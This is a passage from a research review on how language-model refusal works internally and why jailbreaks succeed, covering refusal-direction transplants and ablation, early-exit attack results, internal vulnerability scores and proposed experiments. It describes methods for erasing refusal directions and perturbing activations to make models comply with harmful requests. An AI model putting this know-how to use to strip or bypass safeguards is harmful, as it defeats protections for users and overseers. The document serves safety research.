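The equivalent measurement for harm didn't work. In 71 of the 75 pretraining runs, the harm direction at the last token of the request mostly reflected which token that was. Of the instructions used to calculate it, 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The link with break rates was never larger than 0.14. Anyone comparing models by how strongly they represent harm would need to rule out a similar artefact.

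To test whether the refusal signal causes the differences, Chang and colleagues transplanted it from one model to another. On each prompt, they adjusted the activation of model $M$ along its own refusal direction until its projection was as far above or below $M$'s average as model $O$'s projection was above or below $O$'s average. They then measured how far the edited model, $M'$, had moved towards breaking on the same prompts as $O$:

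$$\text{closure} = \frac{r(M', O) - r(M, O)}{r(M, M_{\text{twin}}) - r(M, O)}$$

$M_{\text{twin}}$ comes from the same pretraining run as $M$. A closure of 0 means the edit made no difference, and 1 means $M'$ resembles $O$ as closely as $M$ resembles its twin.

| Transplant, first three pairs of models | Closure |
|---|---|
| Layer 13 | 48% |
| Layer 11 | 3% |
| Layer 13, with values assigned to the wrong prompts | −123% |

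Nine more pairs gave nearly the same result at layer 13, with a closure of 49.5%. One number per prompt therefore accounts for about half of the difference in weak points between two pretraining runs. The layer-11 result is less clear than its average suggests, because the three pairs ranged from −28% to 23%.

But this is almost no evidence about $a_m$. If one model breaks 20 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, that constant difference doesn't affect the correlation. The transplant has the same limitation because it is designed to leave the model's average refusal signal unchanged. In the first three pairs, it changed the average break rate by at most 0.8 percentage points.

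A simpler experiment did change the average break rate. In one model, the researchers changed the refusal signal by the same amount on every prompt. Strengthening it by two standard deviations cut the rate from 48% to 21%, and weakening it by the same amount raised the rate to 74%. This fits the earlier suggestion that the strength of refusal mechanisms may matter as much as their number. But the experiment artificially changed a single model, so it doesn't show that models with naturally stronger signals break less often.

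Comparing signal strength between models is also difficult. Models from different pretraining runs had almost perpendicular refusal directions, with an average cosine similarity of −0.02, even though they shared the same architecture and training data. When Chang and colleagues rotated one model's direction to fit another's activations, erasing the rotated direction removed much of the second model's refusal in 11 of 12 cases. So the models seem to have learned similar mechanisms in different coordinates.

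Their ablation results also show that comparing models at one fixed layer could make a poor choice of layer look like a difference in how widely refusal is spread within them. When the researchers erased the direction from layer 11 in every model, models from one pretraining run complied with only 43% to 51% of plain harmful requests, compared with 90% to 95% for models from the other two runs. When they chose the layer and token position separately for each model, the first group's compliance rose to between 95% and 97%. Its compliance had been low in the first test because the fixed layer was not the best place to intervene, not because its refusals had more backup mechanisms.

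### Answering from an earlier layer

Some systems save computation by letting a model answer at an early exit, before all its layers have run. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) tests attacks on two such models at different exits. Each model has 32 layers and can stop after layer 15, 18 or 21. Each exit has an extra transformer block trained to imitate the full model's predictions, with the original weights frozen.

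They optimised attack text separately for each exit and tested it on 50 harmful behaviours from each of the HarmBench and AdvBench benchmarks. The last two columns of the table show scores on a sentence-completion test and a general knowledge test, without an attack.

| Model and exit | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench | Sentence completion | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
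| Llama-3-8B, layer 15 | 4% | 2% | 51.9% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 18 | 12% | 0% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 21 | 12% | 12% | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, all layers | 28% | 28% | 79.2% | 62.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 15 | 36% | 46% | 63.0% | 36.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, all layers | 44% | 54% | 76.0% | 40.9% |

Najmuldeen and Mousavi conclude that vulnerability is concentrated in the late layers of Llama-3 but spread across the layers of Llama-2. Lower capability could explain much of the Llama-3 result. At layer 15, its general knowledge score was only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that weak may fail to produce an answer that a judge would count as harmful, even if it doesn't refuse. It may also be harder to steer towards the exact opening words that the attack optimises for, which would explain why the attack's final loss was about three times as high at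 layer 15 as at full depth.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of why early exits are robust. It states that degraded capability under attack can't be the reason, because adding attack text to ordinary test questions changed most scores only slightly. Later it says that the robustness of Llama-3's early exits is closely tied to how little capability has formed by that depth. The second explanation seems better for layer 15. Layer 18 is harder to explain, because general knowledge had almost fully recovered there while attack success was still 12% on one benchmark and zero on the other. However, sentence completion was still far below the full model's level.

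The samples are also small. For Llama-3, the rise from 4% to 28% on HarmBench means 14 successful attacks instead of 2, which is probably a real difference. For Llama-2, the rise from 36% to 44% means 22 instead of 18, which could easily be chance.

It is also unclear whether these models had any safety training. Najmuldeen and Mousavi call them safety-aligned, but identify them only as pretrained LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They don't name a chat version or report how often the models complied without an attack. If they used base models, the success rates don't measure resistance to jailbreaks. If they used chat models, the early exits might still have been poor at refusing, because the exits learned to imitate the full model on a general text corpus and not on harmful requests.

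Even with chat models, attack success at each exit wouldn't measure how widely refusal is spread. A low success rate at layer 15 could mean that the first 15 layers are enough for the model to refuse, or that they aren't enough for it to comply. Llama-2 had the more even profile across exits and broke more often, so if an even profile did indicate more spread, the comparison would count against the hypothesis. But the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to support a conclusion for or against it.

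### Scores meant to measure a model's safety from inside

Other researchers have tried to turn a model's activations into a number that tracks its robustness. *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for ranking models without generating any answers. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Latent Vulnerability Score, which measures how easily disturbing a model's activations makes it unsafe. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for an internal axis that explains why the same model breaks more often under some system prompts than others.

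| Work | What the comparison covers | Internal measurement | What it was compared with | Did it beat plain refusal rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 36 models | Separation between activations in different kinds of conversation | Average score on 21 safety tests | Not tested |
| Jiang and colleagues | Three models and an altered version of each | Loss of safety per unit of disturbance | The difference between original and altered versions | Yes, within each pair |
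| Park and colleagues | One model under six system prompts | Position on an axis fitted to jailbreak outcomes | Attack success under each prompt | Yes, but plain refusal rates were identical |

Lin and colleagues come closest to the comparison between models that the hypothesis needs. They run each model on four kinds of conversation: harmless ones (B), jailbreaks (J), plain harmful requests (P), and jailbreaks in which a standard refusal replaces the assistant's replies (R). As each conversation proceeds, they measure the angle at which the activations turn away from their usual range in harmless conversations. They then calculate how different these angles are between two kinds of conversation, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. Writing $D_s(X,Y)$ for the result at stage $s$ of the conversation, the model's score is

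$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\sum_s D_s(J,B)}{\sum_s D_s(P,B)} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\min_s D_s(J,R)}{\max_s D_s(J,R)}$$

The first term is large if jailbreaks look as different from harmless conversations as plain harmful requests do. The second is large if jailbreaks stay distinct from refusals throughout the conversation.

Lin and colleagues report strong agreement between this ranking and one based on conventional safety tests, at less than 1% of the cost. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. They plot the tau values but don't state them in the text, and they don't compare the score with plain refusal rates.

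A rough check using their results table is much less favourable. Across the 35 models with complete entries, the internal score has a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with the table's overall safety score. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, has the lowest internal score and the third-highest safety score. Scores on the test with no attack have a higher rank correlation with the overall safety score, about 0.5, although this is also one of the 21 tests.

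The table may not match the data behind the paper's figures. It lists identical internal values for two models, and its no-attack score for Llama-2-7B, 47 out of 100, is surprisingly low for a model that refuses nearly all plain harmful requests. Still, these numbers provide no evidence that the internal score predicts robustness better than testing whether a model refuses plain harmful requests.

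The ranking also depends somewhat on the data used to calculate it. Rankings based on different sets of jailbreak conversations had an average correlation of 0.72. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model towards or away from safety, the separation between its activations usually changed before its refusal rate did. The rate of unsafe answers changed at about the same time as the separation, so the separation was not a consistent early sign of those changes.

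The score doesn't measure how the separation is spread across layers. Lin and colleagues average the activations within three groups of layers and then average the results across the groups, which discards most of the information about where in the network the separation arises.

Jiang and colleagues designed the Latent Vulnerability Score to detect weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. They add a small disturbance $\delta$, optimised to make the model start complying, to the activations at one layer. If $S$ is a rating of how harmless an answer is, and $y$ and $y'$ are the answers before and after the disturbance, then

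$$\mathrm{LVS} = \frac{\max\big(S(y) - S(y'),\, 0\big)}{\log\big(1 + \|\delta\|_2\big) + 10^{-4}}$$

A high score means that a small disturbance does a lot of damage. The model's score is the median over the test prompts.

They compared three open models with versions that they had deliberately altered to refuse normally but give way under a small internal disturbance. Plain harmful requests didn't reveal the change, since the altered versions complied no more often than the originals. Nor did a probe trained on the originals' activations. The Latent Vulnerability Score did, at the layer where the weakness had been placed:

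| Model | Score, original | Score, altered | Plain harmful requests answered, original | Plain harmful requests answered, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.23 | 0.71 | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.08 | 0.22 | 13% | 5% |

The difference was statistically clear for Gemma and Llama but not for Qwen. Some evidence suggests that it also matters for jailbreak prompts. On Llama, the only model tested this way, optimised text succeeded on 52% of 25 harmful behaviours against the altered version and 16% against the original. On a separate set of 15 jailbreak prompts, the success rate rose from 0% to 33% on Llama but fell from 7% to 0% on Gemma.

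This is the best evidence that an internal measurement can reveal vulnerability that refusal rates don't show. But Jiang and colleagues built the models to have the weakness that the score detected. They describe the models as proof that such a gap can exist, not as proof that ordinary training produces it.

The score also can't rank different models. Among the three original models, Qwen has the lowest score and so looks the most robust, yet it complied most often with both plain harmful requests and jailbreak prompts. One reason is that the score measures how much safety a model loses relative to its own starting point, so a model that already answers every harmful request scores close to zero. The score also depends on the scale of each model's activations, so Jiang and colleagues advise comparing it only within one architecture.

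They audited five released models with other internal attacks, and there the results mostly followed plain compliance rates:

| Released model | Plain harmful requests answered | Answered under an optimised internal disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 23% |
| Dolphin-2.9 (safety training removed) | 73% | 92% |

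Disturbing these models' activations revealed little more than plain requests did. The version with circuit breakers also resisted every internal disturbance that Jiang and colleagues tried, but *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that attacks designed against circuit breakers easily bypass them. So resistance to these disturbances doesn't guarantee resistance to adaptive prompts.

### When the same model breaks at different rates

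A model's break rate is harder to predict if it changes with the system prompt. Park and colleagues kept each jailbreak prompt fixed and changed only the target model's system prompt, which either contained one of five harmless personality descriptions, such as conscientious or extraverted, or had no description. They tested seven open models against three attacks, and at least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations.

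The conscientious personality raised Llama-2-7B's attack success rate from 2% to 58% under an attack guided by the model's token probabilities. Each of fifteen ordinary role prompts, such as one for an English tutor, also raised the rate, to between 10% and 86%. For Llama-3.1-8B, one personality lowered the rate from 54% to 2% under a genetic-search attack.

Refusal rates on plain harmful requests did not reveal this, because those requests never succeeded with any of the personalities. Park and colleagues therefore collected Llama-2-13B's activations at the end of 300 prompts, which combined 50 harmful requests with six system prompts, and trained a probe to distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones. The average position of each system prompt's activations along the probe's axis had a correlation of 0.94 with attack success rates.

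That correlation rests on only six points, and Park and colleagues had fitted the axis to the outcomes of the same attacks. The 15 role prompts are a better test because the researchers hadn't used them to train the probe. On those prompts the correlation fell to 0.61, so the axis accounted for about 37% of the variance in attack success. That is still useful, since plain refusal rates would have accounted for none of it. But finding the axis requires jailbreaking the model many times. The researchers also tested it on only one model under one attack, comparing different states of that model, and did not use it to compare models.

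Changing the system prompt can also reverse which of two models is easier to break. With no personality description, the attack guided by token probabilities succeeded 2% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 14% on Llama-2-13B. With the conscientious personality, it succeeded 58% of the time on Llama-2-7B and still 14% on Llama-2-13B. The choice of attack matters at least as much. With no personality description, the same attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B 88% of the time, while genetic search never did. An internal measurement that predicted one of these rates well could be badly wrong about the other.

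## Experiments that could settle the question

Two gaps keep the question open. Nobody has measured how widely refusal is spread in a large set of comparable models, and the training methods that spread refusal also change other things. Three experiments could do much to fill these gaps. They combine published designs, but nobody has run them. The cheapest comes first.

### Measuring 150 existing models

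The first experiment needs no new training. Chang and colleagues released the weights of their 150 safety-trained models, along with a judge's labels for each jailbreak prompt. A team could measure spread, refusal dimension and layer location in every model, then check whether any of them correlates with how often jailbreaks succeed.

Spread is the hardest to measure, because the effects of disabling different layers don't add up. One remedy is to disable layers one after another in many random orders. To disable a layer, the team would replace its update with the update from a matched harmless request, which should damage the model less than deleting it. If $R(B)$ is the refusal rate with the layers in set $B$ disabled, the contribution of layer $l$ is

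$$\phi_l = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[R(B_{m,l}) - R(B_{m,l}\cup\{l\})\Big]$$

where $B_{m,l}$ contains the layers that were disabled before $l$ in the $m$-th order. This is an estimate of the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result among contributors. The contributions always sum to the total drop in refusals. Some may be negative, because some layers push against refusal. The effective number of layers would use only the positive ones.

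Shapley values can't show whether layers back each other up or are all needed. Suppose two layers produce refusal. If either is enough, disabling one changes nothing, and disabling the other as well ends refusal. If both are needed, disabling either one ends refusal. In both cases, each layer's average over the two possible orders is half the total drop. The same runs can separate the two cases if the team also records how many layers it had to disable before refusals fell by half. That number is two if either layer is enough and one if both are needed.

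This would take little compute. Each model has 16 layers, so 20 random orders on 256 harmful requests would take about 82,000 answers per model. Chang and colleagues generated and judged about 125,000 answers per model in 1.87 H200-hours (one H200-hour is an hour on one Nvidia H200 processor). At that rate, all 150 models would take roughly 185 H200-hours, less than 4% of the compute for training and testing them.

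The smallest correlation that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$r_{\min} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

This is 0.32 with the 75 pretraining runs as separate data points, and 0.54 with only the averages for the 25 data recipes. A correlation of 0.32 would be useful evidence but a poor basis for predictions. It would explain a tenth of the variance, and jailbreaks would succeed about 1.5 percentage points less often on a model with spread one standard deviation above average.

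The first figure is optimistic because runs that share a recipe aren't independent. If recipes explained as much of the variation in spread as in break rates, the 75 runs would be equivalent to about 47 independent ones, and the smallest detectable correlation would rise to 0.40. The most convincing analysis would compare runs only with others from the same recipe, because the pretraining data then couldn't explain the result. It could detect correlations as small as about 0.38.

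The team should also analyse the break rate separately for two groups of jailbreak prompts. Of the 3,212 prompts, 2,000 come from a collection called WildJailbreak, and the models' safety data included nearly 50,000 training examples from the same collection. The other 1,212 prompts use jailbreak templates written by people and are a better test of how the models handle unfamiliar attacks.

The experiment should also measure the models after safety training. When Chang and colleagues used the base models to forecast which prompts would break a particular run's models, the forecast had almost no predictive value (0.014, with an interval that included zero).

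A positive result wouldn't show that spread protects models from jailbreaks, because something else about a pretraining run could affect both spread and resistance. A null result would also be hard to interpret, because all 150 models had the same safety training and their spread may hardly differ.

### A randomised test of spread

The second experiment would create the differences in spread deliberately. A team would take several base models, make four copies of each, and give every copy the same instruction training and the same safety data. Only the way the copies learn from the safety data would differ:

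| Arm | Safety training |
|---|---|
| Few layers | Updates only four middle layers |
| Free | Updates every layer |
| Forced spread | Updates every layer, with random parts of the network disabled on harmful requests |
| Harmless-only control | Updates every layer, with the same parts disabled at the same rate, but only on harmless requests |

The forced-spread arm follows the methods of Huang et al. and Xie et al., but would disable MLP blocks as well as attention heads. The control is needed because random disabling is a general way to prevent overfitting, and might make a model more robust without spreading refusal. If the forced-spread models resist jailbreaks better than the free models but no better than the control models, spread probably isn't the reason.

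The few-layers arm relies on Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finding that training 16 middle layers was often enough to make a reasoning model refuse. This arm may be harder to match on ability than their results suggest, because their low-rank method was not effective when they used it to train an instruction-following model to refuse.

The safety data must be identical in every arm. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data in their main recipe with the same number of examples from other public sources, the judged break rate fell from 49% to 25%. That drop is several times larger than the effects this experiment would be designed to detect.

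Later training stages can also include safety training. In the same study, 14,534 of the 378,301 pairs used for preference training repeated a safety prompt word for word. If that stage updated every layer, it could undo the restriction in the few-layers arm. The team would have to remove those pairs or apply each arm's rules to them.

The arms should match on refusal of plain harmful requests, over-refusal and general ability. Otherwise, one arm might seem more robust only because its models refuse more readily or are less able to answer. The team could choose each arm's training length in a pilot on separate base models, then keep it fixed for the main run. Discarding unmatched models after the main run would be worse, because the remaining models in each arm might differ in other ways.

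Chang and colleagues' experience suggests that the tolerance for matching shouldn't be too tight. They required refusal rates on seven sets of prompts to be within 3 points of a published model's, and missed on one set by 2.2 points. Their two post-training seeds differed by 5.6 points on that set, so it would make more sense to match the average refusal rates of whole arms than those of individual models.

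Matching could remove some of the real benefit of spread, which might protect against jailbreaks partly by making all refusals more reliable. The team should therefore also report an unmatched comparison at equal amounts of training.

Before testing jailbreaks, the team must confirm that spread changed. This check should use a different intervention from the one used in training, since a model trained with parts missing will cope well when the same kind of part is removed. Swapping in updates from harmless requests, as in the first experiment, would work. A reasonable requirement is that halving refusals takes disabling at least twice as many layers in the forced-spread arm as in the free arm.

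Two more arms could test refusal dimension separately. Labunets raised it by varying how the training refusals begin, so both arms could use the same refusals, one with a single opening and the other with 16. Comparing them would show whether the protection against erased directions extends to jailbreak prompts.

### How many base models the test needs

The number of models matters more than the number of prompts. With 20 answers to each of the 3,212 prompts, random sampling of answers adds only 0.15 points of error to a model's break rate. The particular base model adds 2.7 points, and the order of the post-training examples adds 2.1. Together, they typically move a single model's break rate 3.44 points from the average for its recipe.

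If the two arms use separate base models, the number needed per arm to detect a difference $\Delta$ is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

with $\sigma = 3.44$. If every base model goes through both arms, its own contribution cancels out and $\sigma$ falls to 2.1.

| Difference in break rate | Separate base models, per arm | Same base models in both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8 | 3 |
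| 3 points | 21 | 8 |
| 2 points | 47 | 18 |

Using the same base models also takes much less compute. The separate design needs 42 1-billion-parameter runs from one recipe to detect a 3-point difference, but only three per recipe are available. At about 745 H200-hours per run, the other 39 would take about 29,000 H200-hours. The paired design can use eight existing base models from eight different recipes, and training and testing four copies of each would take about 1,000 H200-hours.

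These sample sizes rest on several assumptions:

- The formula uses a normal approximation, which is too generous for small samples. A t-test would need about ten base models instead of eight, and three base models would be too few for any purpose.
- The paired figures assume that forced spread helps every base model equally. If its effect varied between them with a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting an average effect of 3 points would take 16.
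- The 3.44 figure is itself uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 2.96 to 3.88, which puts the 21 in the table anywhere between 16 and 27.
- New training methods might add more random variation than Chang and colleagues' standard one.

All the points are on the scale of Chang and colleagues' judge, which gave an average break rate nearly twice as high as human labels did. A 3-point difference on that scale is therefore about 1.6 points on the scale of human labels. Correcting for this hardly changes how much of the variation comes from base models and how much from post-training, so pairing still has an advantage.

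Forced spread would have to outperform both the free arm and the harmless-only control. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting each difference has about a 70% chance of detecting both, so a careful team would use more than the minimum sample size.

### Whether spread itself makes the difference

Even if the model in the forced-spread arm clearly resisted jailbreaks better, that would show only that this kind of training works. The training might also strengthen the refusal signal or make the model refuse later in its answers, and either change could be the cause of the improvement.

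Mediation analysis tries to divide an effect among the routes it takes. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied it to language models, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) surveys later interpretability research in the same terms. Even if training is randomised, checking statistically whether models with more spread are also more robust is not a fair comparison, because something else may influence both spread and robustness. *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that, for this reason, information that is adequate for comparing two treatments can be inadequate for dividing up their effects. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) lists the absence of such shared influences among the assumptions that mediation analysis needs.

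Researchers can get around this in neural networks in a way that is rarely possible in medicine. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* points out that they can intervene on any unit of a model and see what the model then produces. They can't set spread directly, because it is a property of the whole network, but they can try to reverse it.

One experiment would remove most layers' contributions to the refusal signal in a forced-spread model, then scale up the few remaining layers' contributions until the total signal on plain harmful requests returns to its original level. The model would refuse about as strongly as before, but using fewer layers. If jailbreaks then succeeded about as often as on the free models, spread would be the likely reason for the earlier gain in robustness. If the model stayed robust, the gain probably came from something else. As a control, an edit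 of the same size along random directions would show how much damage comes from editing the model at all.

This resembles what statisticians call an interventional indirect effect. As *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) explains, that measure changes one intermediate variable to its value under the new treatment and holds the others at their old values. Let $V(s,q)$ be the break rate of a model with spread $s$ and refusal signal strength $q$, with subscript 0 for free training and 1 for forced spread. The part of the effect due to spread is then

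$$\mathrm{IE}_{\text{spread}} = V(s_1, q_0) - V(s_0, q_0)$$

The reversal test holds the signal at $q_1$ instead of $q_0$, so it would give the same result only if spread has the same effect at both strengths. It also depends on the team having found all the directions that carry refusal. A model might look robust after the edit because it can still refuse in ways the edit missed.

### A separate test of entanglement

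The third experiment would vary how closely safety is mixed with general abilities. Sam and colleagues came close to this by introducing safety data at different points in pretraining, but their earlier starts also gave the model more safety data. A better test would give every model the same safety text and the same total number of tokens, and change only the arrangement:

- **Separate:** the safety text comes in one block after the rest of the training data.
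- **Mixed:** the same text is scattered evenly among the rest.
- **Combined:** the same text is joined to ordinary tasks on related subjects, so that the model meets safety judgements and useful skills in the same documents.

Pairing is harder in this experiment because starting two pretraining runs from the same random seed does little to keep them similar. When Chang and colleagues repeated a run with the same seed, the two runs' final weights were 94% as far apart as those of runs with different seeds. The arms would instead have to branch from the same partly trained model.

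Late branching may be enough to have an effect. Chang and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who found that branches of one run that differed only in the last 1% of their tokens refused differently after identical post-training. If the branches covered the last 10%, each would take about 75 H200-hours. Three branches from each of eight partly trained models would take about 1,800 H200-hours, plus about 760 for post-training and testing. Pretraining the eight shared models would add over 5,000 if no suitable checkpoints existed. Eight is a guess, because nobody has measured how much break rates vary between branches like these.

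The team would again need to check that the treatment worked, and each sense of entanglement needs its own check. If entanglement means that removing refusal damages the model's other abilities, the team could try several known methods of removing refusal and record the smallest loss of ability among those that get the model to comply with 90% of harmful requests. An attacker would choose the least damaging method, so heavy damage from one clumsy method doesn't show that a model is entangled.

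To test for shared understanding, the team could put harmless and harmful requests into the same unusual format. The model's accuracy on the harmless ones would measure how well it understands the format. If safety draws on that understanding, refusals of the harmful ones should rise with that accuracy. This test is closer to what matters for jailbreak prompts and needs no changes to the model's weights.

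A team with enough money could cross the two experiments by giving every branch both free and forced-spread safety training. This would show whether spread helps more when safety is entangled. Detecting this interaction takes about four times as many base models as detecting an average effect of the same size, so it would be a poor first experiment.

### Attacks, judges and a stronger baseline

The attacks should cover role-play, prompts rewritten by another model, optimised text, disguised formats and conversations over several turns. The safety data and all pilot tests should exclude at least two of these classes. Results for each class matter more than an overall average, because spreading refusal should help most when the model still detects harm and least when the prompt hides it.

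The team must also repeat every automated search on every model, with the same limit on queries and computing time, because attacks developed on one arm could make the others look safer than they are. When Chang and colleagues compared models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data, the models' weak points correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.81 for separate runs with the same safety data. People who know how each arm was trained should also have equal time to design attacks against it. The team should plot the success rate against effort to distinguish an arm that takes ten times as many queries to break from one that never breaks.

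An inaccurate judge could create a difference between arms that doesn't exist. When Chang and colleagues' judge said that a jailbreak had succeeded, people agreed only 53% of the time, although it caught 98% of the real successes. The judged rate is roughly

$$\text{judged rate} = \text{true rate}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

where recall is the share of real successes that the judge catches and precision is the share of its reported successes that are real. Suppose the true rate is 27.8% in both arms, but one arm's refusals are phrased more clearly and the judge's precision there is 60% instead of 53%. The judged rates would be 45% and 51%, a gap of 6 points with no real difference behind it.

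People should therefore check the judge separately in each arm, without knowing which arm an answer came from. A better judge would help more than a larger audit. If the judge had 53% precision and people checked 400 reported successes per arm, uncertainty about the judge alone would add a standard error of 1.8 points to the corrected difference. With 95% precision and the same audit size, it would add about 0.4 points.

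A measure of depth is useful only if it adds information that simpler tests don't provide. The team could predict each model's break rate from its plain refusal rate, over-refusal and general ability, then see whether adding spread or entanglement improves predictions for recipes left out of the fit. The simpler tests should capture differences that the plain refusal rate misses. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) examined models that refused every request in a benchmark when they always chose their most likely next token. The probability of reaching harmful answers by other likely paths still varied about a hundredfold between these models. Someone who compared depth only with the plain refusal rate could mistake information already in the model's output probabilities for a discovery about its internals.

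### Fixing the analysis in advance

Measurements of a model's internals can depend heavily on which layer and token position researchers choose. On the first twelve models that Chang and colleagues studied, the link between differences in refusal signal and differences in weak points was 0.10 when they read each model at its own best layer and token position, 0.36 at one fixed layer and position, and about 0.6 at the last token in later layers. All three choices are defensible. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) concludes that evidence about circuits in general doesn't survive this kind of variation, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable estimates can lead to unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

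Preregistration limits this freedom because researchers publish their hypotheses, design and planned analysis before they collect data, then report any departures from the plan. In *Preregistering NLP Research*, Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) proposed preregistration questions for different kinds of language-processing study and argued for registered reports. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) continues the debate, assuming that reviewers would assess such plans in advance.

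*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template that fits these experiments well. Researchers using it state the exact model checkpoints, full prompts, sampling settings, judge version and rules for excluding answers. They also state how many variations they tried in pilots, and which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory. To show why preregistration matters, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether irrelevant numbers bias language models, and the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on the version.

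The team should name one main measure each of spread, dimension and location in its plan for the depth experiments. Testing all three on the 75 runs, with a standard correction for multiple tests, would raise the smallest detectable correlation from 0.32 to 0.36. The team should also calculate each measure on two separate halves of the prompts, because a measure that ranks the models differently on the two halves can't predict much.

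Another safeguard is to apply each measure where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a result with results from randomised versions of the model or data. For refusal dimension, the team could shuffle which prompts count as harmful and recalculate the measure $B$ times. If $T$ is the real result and $T_b$ a shuffled one, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{1 + B}$$

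The statistic $T$ must be larger when the pattern is stronger. If shuffling makes little difference, the measure describes prompts in general and not refusal.

The plan also needs rules for stopping. Chang and colleagues had registered that they would stop and investigate if their training pipeline failed a second check against a published model. The pipeline narrowly failed, and they disclosed that they began the main training before finding the cause. A later test traced most of the gap between the two models to a small difference from an earlier stage of training, and the whole gap was no larger than the variation between their own training seeds. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a stricter practice. Before each paid experiment, its researchers wrote down what they would do for every possible outcome, including unwelcome ones, two of which occurred. For the spread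 experiment, the most important rule is that the jailbreak results don't count for or against the hypothesis if training fails to change spread.

### From small models to frontier ones

Results from models with 1 billion parameters may not apply to the most capable systems. Even among the small models in Chang and colleagues' main recipe, the judged break rate fell with size, from 78% at 150 million parameters to 70% at 300 million and 49% at 1 billion. The link between refusal signal and weak points also grew stronger with size. At 150 million parameters it peaked at 0.34, in the last layer only, while at 1 billion it was about 0.6 across several late layers.

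Frontier models also go through far more reinforcement learning, a stage that Chang and colleagues left out. Many of them reason before they answer, so the components that produce a refusal can change during the reasoning. A small model may resist a disguised request only because it doesn't understand it. Frontier models understand disguised requests that a small model can't follow, so shared understanding could be much more useful in them.

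The effects of a training method can change with model size, even among ordinary open models. For example, the effect of Chua and colleagues' coupling method against code obfuscation varied with model size.

The randomised test of spread is easier to scale up than the test of entanglement because it needs only post-training. A team could repeat it on existing open base models with about 8 and 70 billion parameters and check whether the effect keeps the same sign and appears for the same classes of attack. Repeating pretraining takes far more compute. Chang and colleagues cite a set of ten 7-billion-parameter runs that took about 15,000 hours each on the older A100 processor.

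For larger models, researchers should report the effect as a change in odds or in the effort an attacker needs, because a 3-point difference means little when jailbreaks succeed only 1% of the time. Only the developers of closed frontier models can run the test on them with the outside filters switched off. For a first check, they could measure spread in the training checkpoints they already have and compare it with their own jailbreak test results.

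### What each result would mean

The team should decide in advance what counts as no effect. With eight base models in the paired design, the 95% interval would extend about 2 points on either side of the estimate, so an estimate near zero would rule out a 3-point benefit but not a 1-point one.

| Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Spread correlates with lower break rates in the 150 models, but forcing it makes no difference | Something else about pretraining affects both |
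| Forced spread beats the free arm and the control, and concentrating refusal again removes the gain | Spread protects models of this size against jailbreaks |
| Forced spread and the harmless-only control improve equally | The gain comes from random disabling in general, not from spreading refusal |
| Forced spread wins, but the gain survives when refusal is concentrated again | The training works for another reason, such as other ways of refusing that the edit missed |
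| Forced spread raises the measured spread, and the interval rules out a 3-point benefit | Spread has little practical value at this size |
| Forced spread helps against role-play and optimised text but not disguised formats | Extra routes to refusal help only when the model recognises harm |
| Forced spread helps against a fixed list of attacks but not against attacks repeated for each model | The training moved the weak points without removing them |
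| Mixing safety into pretraining makes refusal costlier to remove but doesn't change jailbreak rates | Entanglement protects against changes to weights, not against prompts |
| Mixing safety into pretraining improves refusal of disguised requests the model understands | Shared understanding protects against some prompts |
| Depth predicts break rates, but no better than ordinary refusal tests and output probabilities | Depth may matter, but developers don't need to measure it |
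| Training doesn't change spread or entanglement | The experiment failed and says nothing about the hypothesis |
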